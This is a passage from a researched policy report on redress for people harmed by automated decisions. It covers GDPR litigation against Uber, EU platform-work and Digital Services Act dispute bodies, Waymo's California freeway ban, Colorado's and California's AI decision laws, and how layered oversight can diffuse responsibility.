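The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that defence in April 2023. According to Fountain Court Chambers, it found that, on the facts, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The dismissals therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had to disclose which factors it took into account and, in general terms, how much weight it gave them. The court also refused to let the companies withhold this information as a trade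 secret.

The Uber ruling came eight months before the CJEU's ruling in OQ's case and dealt with a different excuse. SCHUFA had said that somebody else made the decision, while Uber said that a person inside the company did. A driver alone would find Uber's claim very hard to disprove, since only the company knows what its reviewers do.

Uber then failed to hand over what the court had ordered. In October 2023 a court imposed €584,000 in penalty payments over the dismissal of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Few people who had lost their income could have brought a second case to enforce the first ruling.

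Another group of drivers, in France, complained to a regulator about Uber. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped them seek data about Uber's automated decisions, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, represented 171 of them in the complaint, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and dismissing drivers between 2018 and 2022 without giving them enough information.

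Uber is appealing the fine. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent dismissals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. The authority disputes the claim about permanent dismissals. Even if the fine is upheld, none of it will go to the drivers, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

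### Legal routes for acting together

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. It can complain to a regulator, challenge the regulator's decision in court, or sue the company. It can also claim compensation for the person if national law allows.

Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's request, though not to claim compensation. In 2022 the CJEU accepted a German law that let a consumer federation sue Meta without a request from any user and without identifying anyone whose rights the company had infringed. This option is particularly useful for people like Nadia, who can't ask anyone to challenge a decision they don't know about. But it exists only in member states that have legislated for it.

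Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states have had to apply since June 2023, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a company's illegal practice and to order refunds or compensation for the people it harmed. The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR. Each country decides whether its residents must join a compensation claim or are part of it unless they opt out. Opt-in claims tend to work badly when each person has lost little, because few people will fill in a form to recover €50.

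The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. OQ, who wanted a loan, would probably qualify. The Uber drivers and Nadia probably would not, and would have to rely on national class action laws. Class actions can win large sums, as the one over Australia's Robodebt scheme did, but the laws vary a good deal between countries.

#### The Platform Work Directive

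All these routes begin after a system has done harm. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to involve workers' representatives earlier. It covers people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive also regulates the software that manages these workers. Platforms must explain how automated systems monitor and judge people, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. Larger platforms must pay for an expert to assist the representatives. Unions and similar bodies can take part in legal proceedings on workers' behalf.

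*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives an example of what consultation might catch. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A union representative would probably have asked at the first meeting how the system treated strikes. However, consultation does not give the union a veto, so a platform could still go ahead over its objections.

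In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, reported in the same article, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the result suggests that many workers who get a hearing have a good case.

Nearly all member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries had not even published a draft. Four countries had done so when the deadline passed, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). The fourth was Lithuania, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók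 védelmét* (2026), which adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

The Czech government has published a fairly strong draft for implementing the EU Platform Work Directive. According to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026), workers and their representatives could ask for a review of any automated decision, and the platform would have two weeks to answer. If the decision had infringed a worker's rights, the platform would have to correct it within another two weeks or pay compensation within two months. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had no draft at the end of September.

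The delay matters because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country turns it into national law. A driver in Berlin can still use the GDPR, but the union can't yet use the new rules to insist that Uber consult it. The European Commission can take late countries to the CJEU, which can fine them, though that usually takes years.

### Investigators from outside

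Journalists, academics and campaign groups also investigate systems without acting for anyone in particular. *Outsider Oversight* credits them with exposing faults in software for tenant screening, child welfare, hiring, immigration and criminal justice. Their work has led to successful lawsuits, hearings in Congress, and the withdrawal or redesign of some systems.

Outsiders can find problems that official testers miss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how results differed between demographic groups. It began measuring these differences after *Gender Shades*, an independent study linked to the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League. It then found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, as Raji and colleagues recount.

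Researchers who examined audit laws and proposals argue that in-house audits tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers, because they can cause the company trouble. People who are neither have to rely on someone outside the company. But most of the laws and proposals focused on audits the company controls, or gave access only to a narrow group such as academic researchers.

Outside investigators want the law to give them access to systems and data, and to protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits over how they investigate. Companies have some reason to resist both, because they may hold sensitive data about other people and a competitor could pose as a researcher. Requiring investigators to register and keep personal data confidential would address much of this, but it could exclude small local groups without accreditation.

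Advocates can sometimes collect data from affected people themselves. In 2018 two German organisations, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked people to request their own files from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate them. Journalists who analysed the files found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them. The donors were volunteers, so the files could not show how common such cases were.

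Companies can also use outsiders' work to promote their products. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that its product was completely accurate across demographic groups when measured by a method the American Civil Liberties Union had developed. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal complaints about where Clearview got its photographs.

### When an audit leads to no redress

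An investigator can prove that a system harms people without improving their situation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, asked companies, academics and campaigners about algorithm audits. Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) reports that "there is sometimes insufficient action" after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no way to get redress. The report summarises conversations, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

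Suppose an auditor finds that the tool deducts 20 points for a career gap, and the employer removes the deduction. This helps future applicants but not Nadia. Without the deduction, she would have scored 61, just enough for a recruiter to open her file, but nobody is obliged to tell her. To remedy past rejections, the employer would have to rescore last year's applications, write to everyone who would have passed, and offer them an interview or money. California's rule that employers keep such records for four years makes this possible, but no rule makes the employer do it unless an applicant, advocate or regulator takes up the case.

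An audit report could give an advocate in that position the expert evidence that Nadia couldn't afford. The regulators suggested that they might act on audits that identify harm, make it easier for the public to report harm, and create secure ways for auditors and campaigners to share what they find. A simpler improvement would be to require every auditor who finds a serious fault to estimate how many past decisions it affected. It would then be hard for the company to claim that only future applicants mattered.

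### What advocates can't do

Lawsuits about algorithms take a lot of time and money. De Liban told the federal court that exposing the error in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. A small legal aid office that takes on such a case has less time for evictions. The SyRI coalition had support from the Digital Freedom Fund, a charity that pays for digital rights litigation in Europe, but most people harmed by a local benefits system have no similar support.

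Secrecy makes it harder for advocates to help. Idaho called the formula it used for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret and refused to reveal it until the American Civil Liberties Union sued. EPIC's *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing* describes how Legal Aid of Arkansas, after winning a case about home care, had to go to court again to learn about an algorithm the state used to process unemployment claims. The drivers in Amsterdam won a right to their data, but Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* notes that workers still find it hard to know what to ask for.

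An organisation with limited money will favour cases that it can win and that might set a precedent, so it will look for sympathetic clients and a clear legal fault. Someone with a messy history, or with a problem that few others share, may wait a long time. Job applicants are in a particularly weak position because unions mostly represent people who already have jobs.

Advocates also choose what to ask for, sometimes without consulting the people affected. The union joined the SyRI coalition several months after the case began, which, Hendrickx and Wisman write, gave the coalition the opportunity for direct contact with people who had been subject to the system. The two individual claimants were writers who had criticised SyRI, and nothing suggests that it had ever flagged them. The groups had a good excuse, since the system was secret and they couldn't have found out whom it had flagged.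 Still, someone living in a neighbourhood where SyRI was used might have cared less about privacy than about investigators coming to the door.

In Arkansas the affected people had conflicting interests. According to the plaintiffs' own court filing, 47 percent of recipients had lost hours by May 2016 and 43 percent had gained them. Legal Aid represented people who had lost hours and argued that the most severely disabled had suffered most, which is a good reason to put them first. But a woman whose allowance had risen from 20 hours to 30 could have lost hours if the state went back to the old method, and no lawyer represented her in the case.

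A campaign can reduce these problems by asking affected people early what outcome they want and by saying openly whom it does not speak for. Legal Aid came closer to doing this than the SyRI coalition did, because its case started with clients who called for help.

### AI help with appeals

Software can now do some of an advocate's work very cheaply, and many more people could appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers on the US government's insurance marketplace refused about a fifth of claims in 2023, and that people appealed against fewer than 1 percent of the refusals. Insurers reversed about 44 percent of the decisions that people appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. But even at a much lower success rate, an appeal would still be worth a few minutes' work.

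The best evidence that AI helps comes from complaints about banks and other financial companies. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin (2023) analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. People who appeared to have used a language model to write their complaint were more likely to obtain relief. Because these people might have differed from others in other ways, the researchers also ran controlled experiments. The results supported the explanation that clearer and more persuasive writing improved people's chances, though the experiments measured how people responded to a text, not the outcomes of real claims.

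AI can also help advocates. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave about 200 legal aid workers access to AI tools, and about 90 percent of survey respondents said the tools made them more productive. This result reflects only the respondents' own impressions, and the models have improved greatly since then.

Companies that sell automated appeals deserve more suspicion. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case.

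Today's models could probably do much more than write a good letter. Given the 20 pages of the Arkansas algorithm and Jacobs's answers, a current model could very likely repeat Fries's calculation in a minute or two and find that Jacobs was in the wrong category. With such a model, every recipient could have done the same at home, but they would first have needed to know that an algorithm existed and to get hold of its rules. De Liban learned the details only after he sued.

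If filing an appeal takes almost no time or money, organisations will receive many more appeals, including many weak ones. A benefits office that now handles 200 appeals a year might receive 5,000, and would be tempted to let software answer those too. People with good cases could then find it harder to reach a human.

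## What do regulators, ombudsmen and appeal bodies add?

When a benefits office answers appeals with software, a claimant with a good case needs someone outside the office who can make it reconsider. Auditors and advocates can ask an organisation to explain a decision, withdraw a system or compensate people, but they usually can't force it to. Regulators and courts can, within the limits of the law. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, can usually demand documents but only recommend a remedy, as Australia's did when it examined the Robodebt scheme.

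### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case was refused a phone contract that would have cost only €10 a month, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. She went to the data protection authority. An Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explained why it couldn't.

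That ruling was final, but she still had no explanation. The court that had to enforce it wasn't sure what the company must hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU answered in part that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a company claiming trade secrets must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

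Suppose Nadia had applied in Germany and the employer said that the tool's formula was secret. The authority could read the formula and decide that she may be told only that she would have scored 61 without the gap in her CV. She could use that to contest the rejection, and a competitor would learn very little from it. The developer might object that a competitor could collect such explanations from hundreds of applicants and work out most of the formula. Nadia cannot judge whether that danger is real, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. An official who has seen the formula can judge this much better.

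An auditor generally needs the company's permission to see the formula, but the authority does not. The authority's staff must still be able to understand what they receive, and a language model is much harder to understand than a points formula.

### Taking driverless cars off the freeway

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to overrule it, and the people it might hit never agreed to the risk. In California, two state agencies regulate these cars: the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that local officials can't regulate the cars, which has annoyed some of them.

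Waymo began offering freeway rides in its California robotaxis in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). It had recalled about 3,000 in December 2025, after cars passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions another recall of more than 3,000, over software that led some cars to drive into standing water.

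Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), but the problem returned. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars can still use other roads. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the fault, which puts the burden of proof on the company rather than the regulator. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

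The freeway ban on Waymo's cars could lead to more injuries than it prevents if some passengers now travel with human drivers instead. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company also says the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

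But those figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles. A car could be far safer than a person in ordinary traffic and still be worse at recognising a closed lane with people working in it. The DMV acted on that fault after Waymo had tried and failed to fix it, and left the rest of the service running. That seems reasonable, provided the DMV lifts the ban promptly once the fault is fixed.

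Crash counts are a poor guide to whether the cars should be on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles recorded in California between January and 19 November. Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi company, so it would be expected to have the most crashes. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving its cars in the city tripled last year while its crash rate per mile fell. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles with 20 crashes in one year, and 40 million miles with 60 crashes in the next. Its crashes triple, but its crash rate falls from 2 per million miles to 1.5.

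The DMV could act quickly partly because the fault happened in public. A video of the car trying to pass the patrol cars had circulated widely before the ban was announced. Nobody could have filmed the hiring tool rejecting Nadia, so a regulator with the same power to suspend such tools would often not know when to use it.

### Appeals against social media platforms

Explanations and bans provide no redress to people a system has already harmed. Social media platforms often use software to remove posts and accounts, and the European Union has tried to make redress cheap for their users. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator, including disputes over harmful posts that a platform refused to remove. There are eleven such bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*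 (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

These bodies can't issue binding decisions, because lawmakers feared that would privatise the courts. Platforms only have to engage with them in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The centre, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and by the end of March it had made some 10,300 decisions:

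| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| The centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| The platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The centre therefore disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases it could examine. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Platforms' own appeal procedures, which handle far more cases, have reversed 30 percent of 165 million contested decisions, according to the European Commission.

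A win by default is worth little, because the centre hasn't looked at the case and the platform can ignore the result. Most of these wins go to people who have lost their accounts, which can mean losing an income. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. YouTube at first refused to share content, saying the centre lacked privacy safeguards (The Sun, Malaysia, October 2025). That can be a legitimate objection, and the two have since agreed on how to share data.

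Users who win on the merits may not get much either. Three civil society groups brought complaints about posts, mainly hate speech, that platforms had left up. The centre has sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these complaints and knows of only a handful that they carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. Almost 90 percent of TikTok cases ended in line with the body's view, compared with about 13 percent of cases at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which the body agreed with the platform. Users got what they asked for in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 percent of cases against Meta. Both companies have the same legal duty, so whether a user gets a remedy seems to depend largely on which company she is complaining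 about.

#### Who pays for the appeal

Sullivan and his co-authors blame the fees for some of the trouble. Their argument deserves attention, although they work with a group of online platforms and see the system largely from the platforms' side. In 2018 and 2019 Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment that influenced the Digital Services Act. They found that an outside appeal body made platforms' decisions more accurate. But in the experiment the body's decisions were binding, people paid a fee to complain and got it back if they won, and the platform paid the body only if the platform lost.

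The final law made decisions non-binding and the user's fee optional. Since users can choose between bodies, one that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when the fee fell to zero. Platforms now pay each body for every case it attracts, which gives the body a reason to encourage complaints and perhaps to side with users. An auditor chosen by the company has a reason to side with the company.

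So far there is little sign that the appeal bodies simply give users what they want. In the few account suspensions it could examine, Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform about 65 percent of the time. A fee would discourage some hopeless complaints, but also people with good ones, particularly when Meta will probably ignore the result.

#### The Oversight Board and the Commission

Meta already had an outside appeal body, the Oversight Board, which it created and funded to review its decisions about content. Meta promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, whereas the Article 21 bodies can't issue binding decisions. But the board's power rests on that promise, and it hears only a small fraction of the appeals it receives. It suits disputes that raise a new question of principle, and is of little use to most people who have lost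 an account.

Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that runs the board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes. The Appeals Centre's report criticises Meta by name, and it overturned 71 percent of the Instagram decisions it reviewed that had left content up, which may ease any doubts the grant raises about its independence from Meta.

Only a public authority has forced Meta to change its procedures, and that took more than two and a half years. The European Commission opened an investigation in April 2024 and made a set of Meta's promises legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Within four months, people must be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of between 11 and 20. They must also be able to explain why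 they are appealing and attach evidence, which the Commission had found they couldn't do.

This will help many more people than any dispute body could. But Meta's published promises concern its own forms and don't commit it to following the dispute bodies' decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation between platforms and the bodies. An obvious next step would be for the Commission to investigate whether a company that ignores nearly all adverse decisions is acting in good faith. It could also ask lawmakers to make some decisions binding, with an appeal to the courts. On 4 December the Commission began collecting evidence for a wider evaluation of the Digital Services Act, due by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input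 on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

### What Colorado gave up and kept

Colorado's legislature has cut back what it planned to require of companies before anyone complains. Its 2024 law on AI was meant to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the replacement drops the requirements to have a risk management programme and assess each system's impact, as well as the duty of reasonable care.

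The new law mainly gives rights to the affected person. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must

- tell people that it uses software in an important decision about them, for which a prominent public notice is enough,
- explain in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse decision, what the decision was and what part the software played,
- let them correct inaccurate personal data, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and
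- offer a "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. This fairly demanding standard resembles what European regulators ask for. Colorado's law applies whenever the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so an employer can't escape it by having a recruiter check each score (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026).

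If Nadia had applied for a job in Colorado, she would have learned that software had scored her, which is a real gain. Correcting her data wouldn't have helped, because the gap in her CV is accurate, and she would have had no right to correct the 41 points. She could have asked for a human review, but the employer might have answered that it had 5,000 applicants and couldn't reasonably review them all.

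If she asked how the tool arrived at 41, the employer could claim that this was a trade secret. It would have to tell her that it was withholding something but, unlike Dun & Bradstreet in Europe, it wouldn't have to submit the material to anyone to check the claim. She couldn't sue under the new law either, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. By the end of those 60 days, the employer would have filled the job.

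She could still sue for discrimination under older laws, and the new law makes it slightly easier to do so effectively. Under the new law, developers as well as deployers may be liable for discrimination, and any contract in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination is void. A developer therefore can't sell a biased tool and use the contract to shift all the liability to the employer.

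#### The argument over the rules

The Colorado attorney general's office had to write detailed rules. It published a draft in August and a revised one in October, and adopted the rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They become final 20 days after publication. When a company decides whether a human review is commercially reasonable, it has to consider the possible harm to the person, the cost, the technical difficulty and whether it has qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must give specific evidence for its refusal. Nadia's employer would therefore need more than the number of applicants to justify refusing a review.

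Businesses gained much from the new law but still found the rules too strict. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that nobody had calculated what compliance would cost. The department had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing definite to plan for. It shouldn't reassure applicants much either, since a careless employer might never be scrutinized.

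The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which advocates for children, asked the department for stronger rules, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the public hearing. But the rules could not restore what the legislature had removed, including impact assessments. An assessment might have made Nadia's employer consider, before it rejected anyone, whether penalising career gaps would harm people who had been ill. Now the employer may consider this only if a rejected applicant raises it.

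There is a reasonable case for dropping the assessments, because companies would have assessed themselves and many would probably have produced documents that satisfied the law without changing the software. But even those documents could have been useful to a regulator or in a lawsuit, because they would have shown what the company knew.

The act may also not apply to state and local governments. The department took that view in its letter introducing the October draft, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), although the act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. If the department is right, the act would not help people in the position of the Arkansas home-care recipients when a public agency made the decision.

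The other problem is xAI's lawsuit. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that in April the federal court approved an agreed order that prevents the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, so the deadline would be about 17 December. If xAI makes the request and the court takes until spring to decide, companies may never face a penalty under the act for what they do in January.

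#### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. The comparison below draws mainly on Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
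| Software whose output a human checks | Covered if it affects the outcome | Not covered if the human understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision |
| Before the decision | A short notice | A detailed notice, including how the software works |
| Information afterwards | An explanation of any adverse decision within 30 days | On request, the person's own output and how the business used it |
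| Challenge | Human review if commercially reasonable | A choice between opting out in advance and a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Risk assessment | None | Required |

California gives people stronger rights, but they apply to fewer systems. Nadia's employer rejected her without a human looking at her file, so its tool would probably be covered if the company was large enough. She could ask for her score and learn that it was 41. But she might have no right to opt out or appeal, because a business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A tool that marks people down for illness might well fail this test, but somebody has to find that out, and the employer will say that its tool passes.

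Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the exemption for human involvement gives companies an incentive to add a recruiter and avoid the rules altogether. Colorado's approach is better on this point, but California has kept the risk assessments, which, according to Legal 500, are already compulsory and may apply to these decisions.

### Regulators who wait for complaints

Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. The Colorado legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of SB 26-189, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, or about two days' work a week. The department's other consumer protection staff can help, but an expert test of one hiring tool, at the $40,000 imagined earlier for Nadia's case, would use nearly all the new money.

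A small office will tend to wait for complaints, as New York City did, and may get very few. Colorado's notices should produce more, though perhaps fewer than hoped. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people. If 20 percent of them read the notice, 10 percent of those ask for a review, and 5 percent of those write to the attorney general after the employer refuses, the office will hear from 10 people. Ten letters spread over a year and several employers would look like unrelated grievances.

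Even a right that everyone has on paper can be little known. Appeals Centre Europe's first report called the EU's dispute bodies Europe's best-kept secret. Platforms have to tell users about these bodies, but the centre says none has made progress in doing so clearly. TikTok said it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, then didn't answer when the bodies asked what had happened. Awareness seems to be growing. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, although it had also started accepting Instagram cases and account suspensions in between.

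Advocates can supply some of the missing evidence. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, spent more than a year reporting illegal posts to large platforms and appealing when they refused to act. It found serious flaws in how the platforms applied the new rules. A regulator can learn more from one group's methodical test than from a hundred scattered complaints, because the group knows how many reports it made and what happened to each.

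Regulators could do similar work themselves. Colorado's law makes deployers keep records for at least three years, so the attorney general could pick 30 employers at random and ask each for its notices, its refusals of human review and the reasons it gave. This would reach employers whose applicants never complained, and two days a week might be enough for a modest version. From January 2028 the attorney general must report how many enforcement actions the office brought and how often it gave companies time to correct a violation. Low numbers could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking, and a random sample would help the legislature tell which.

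## Do layers of intermediaries strengthen accountability or spread it thin?

A random inspection by Colorado's attorney general would add another check on a hiring tool that an auditor and a few rejected applicants might already have questioned. Extra checks can make a fault more likely to be caught. If four checkers independently examine a faulty system, and each has an even chance of noticing the fault, all four will miss it only one time in 16. Extra checkers also give people more places to complain, so someone whom the employer ignores can go to the regulator, and then to a union if the regulator ignores them too.

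Adding checkers may not catch more faults if they rely on one another. Suppose the first checker works for the developer and misses a fault half the time. If an auditor accepts that person's report, a regulator reads only the audit, and a judge defers to the regulator, all four will miss the fault half the time, but their four approvals will look more convincing than one.

Critics of layered oversight also worry that with enough people involved, everyone can shift responsibility to someone else. They fear that a company can buy a certificate instead of fixing its software, and that a junior reviewer can end up with the blame.

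### How responsibility gets lost

#### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among government officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) explains that if a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician might give the dose again. So many people had worked on the machine, from programmers to executives, that outsiders could hardly tell who was responsible.

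Intermediaries increase the number of parties who can deflect a complaint, and each of them could be telling the truth. If Nadia complains about her 41 points, the employer can say that the developer built the tool, and the developer can say that the employer chose the cut-off of 60. The auditor can say that nobody asked for a test of career gaps, and the regulator can say that the employer had a valid audit.

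The law can deal with much of this by making the deployer liable to Nadia for the whole decision and leaving it to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. This works less well if the deployer is a small firm that can't pay, so the developer needs duties of its own. This approach also requires that a certified company can still lose in court, as a developer that has passed an audit can under California's SB 813.

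#### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the pipe that clogged and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

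In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, since federal investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system that rarely required intervention, which people do badly, and had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which might have compensated for her inattention.

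The same problem attracts less attention in office work. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Austin Clyde, 2021) argues that companies give reviewers responsibility for decisions but no power over the system that produces them. A recruiter who signs 300 rejections a day from a hiring tool would be easy to blame if the tool turned out to discriminate.

Moral crumple zones don't always form. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, and Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Investigators who start with what the reviewer could see and change are less likely to stop at her mistake. Clear duties also help. If the law requires the employer to give reviewers training, time and authority, as the EU's AI Act partly does, a reviewer's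 lack of all three is evidence against the employer. Even without such duties, the employer should normally be liable for her errors, because it decided how she would work.

#### Audit-washing

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, describes audit-washing, in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit for meeting standards without doing the work. A polluter might advertise a few token green projects in the same way. At worst, the audit excuses harm it should have exposed.

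Outside checks can fail to strengthen accountability. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains outside assessments of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the period assessed. These assessments are less rigorous than audits because they measure a company against its own goals.

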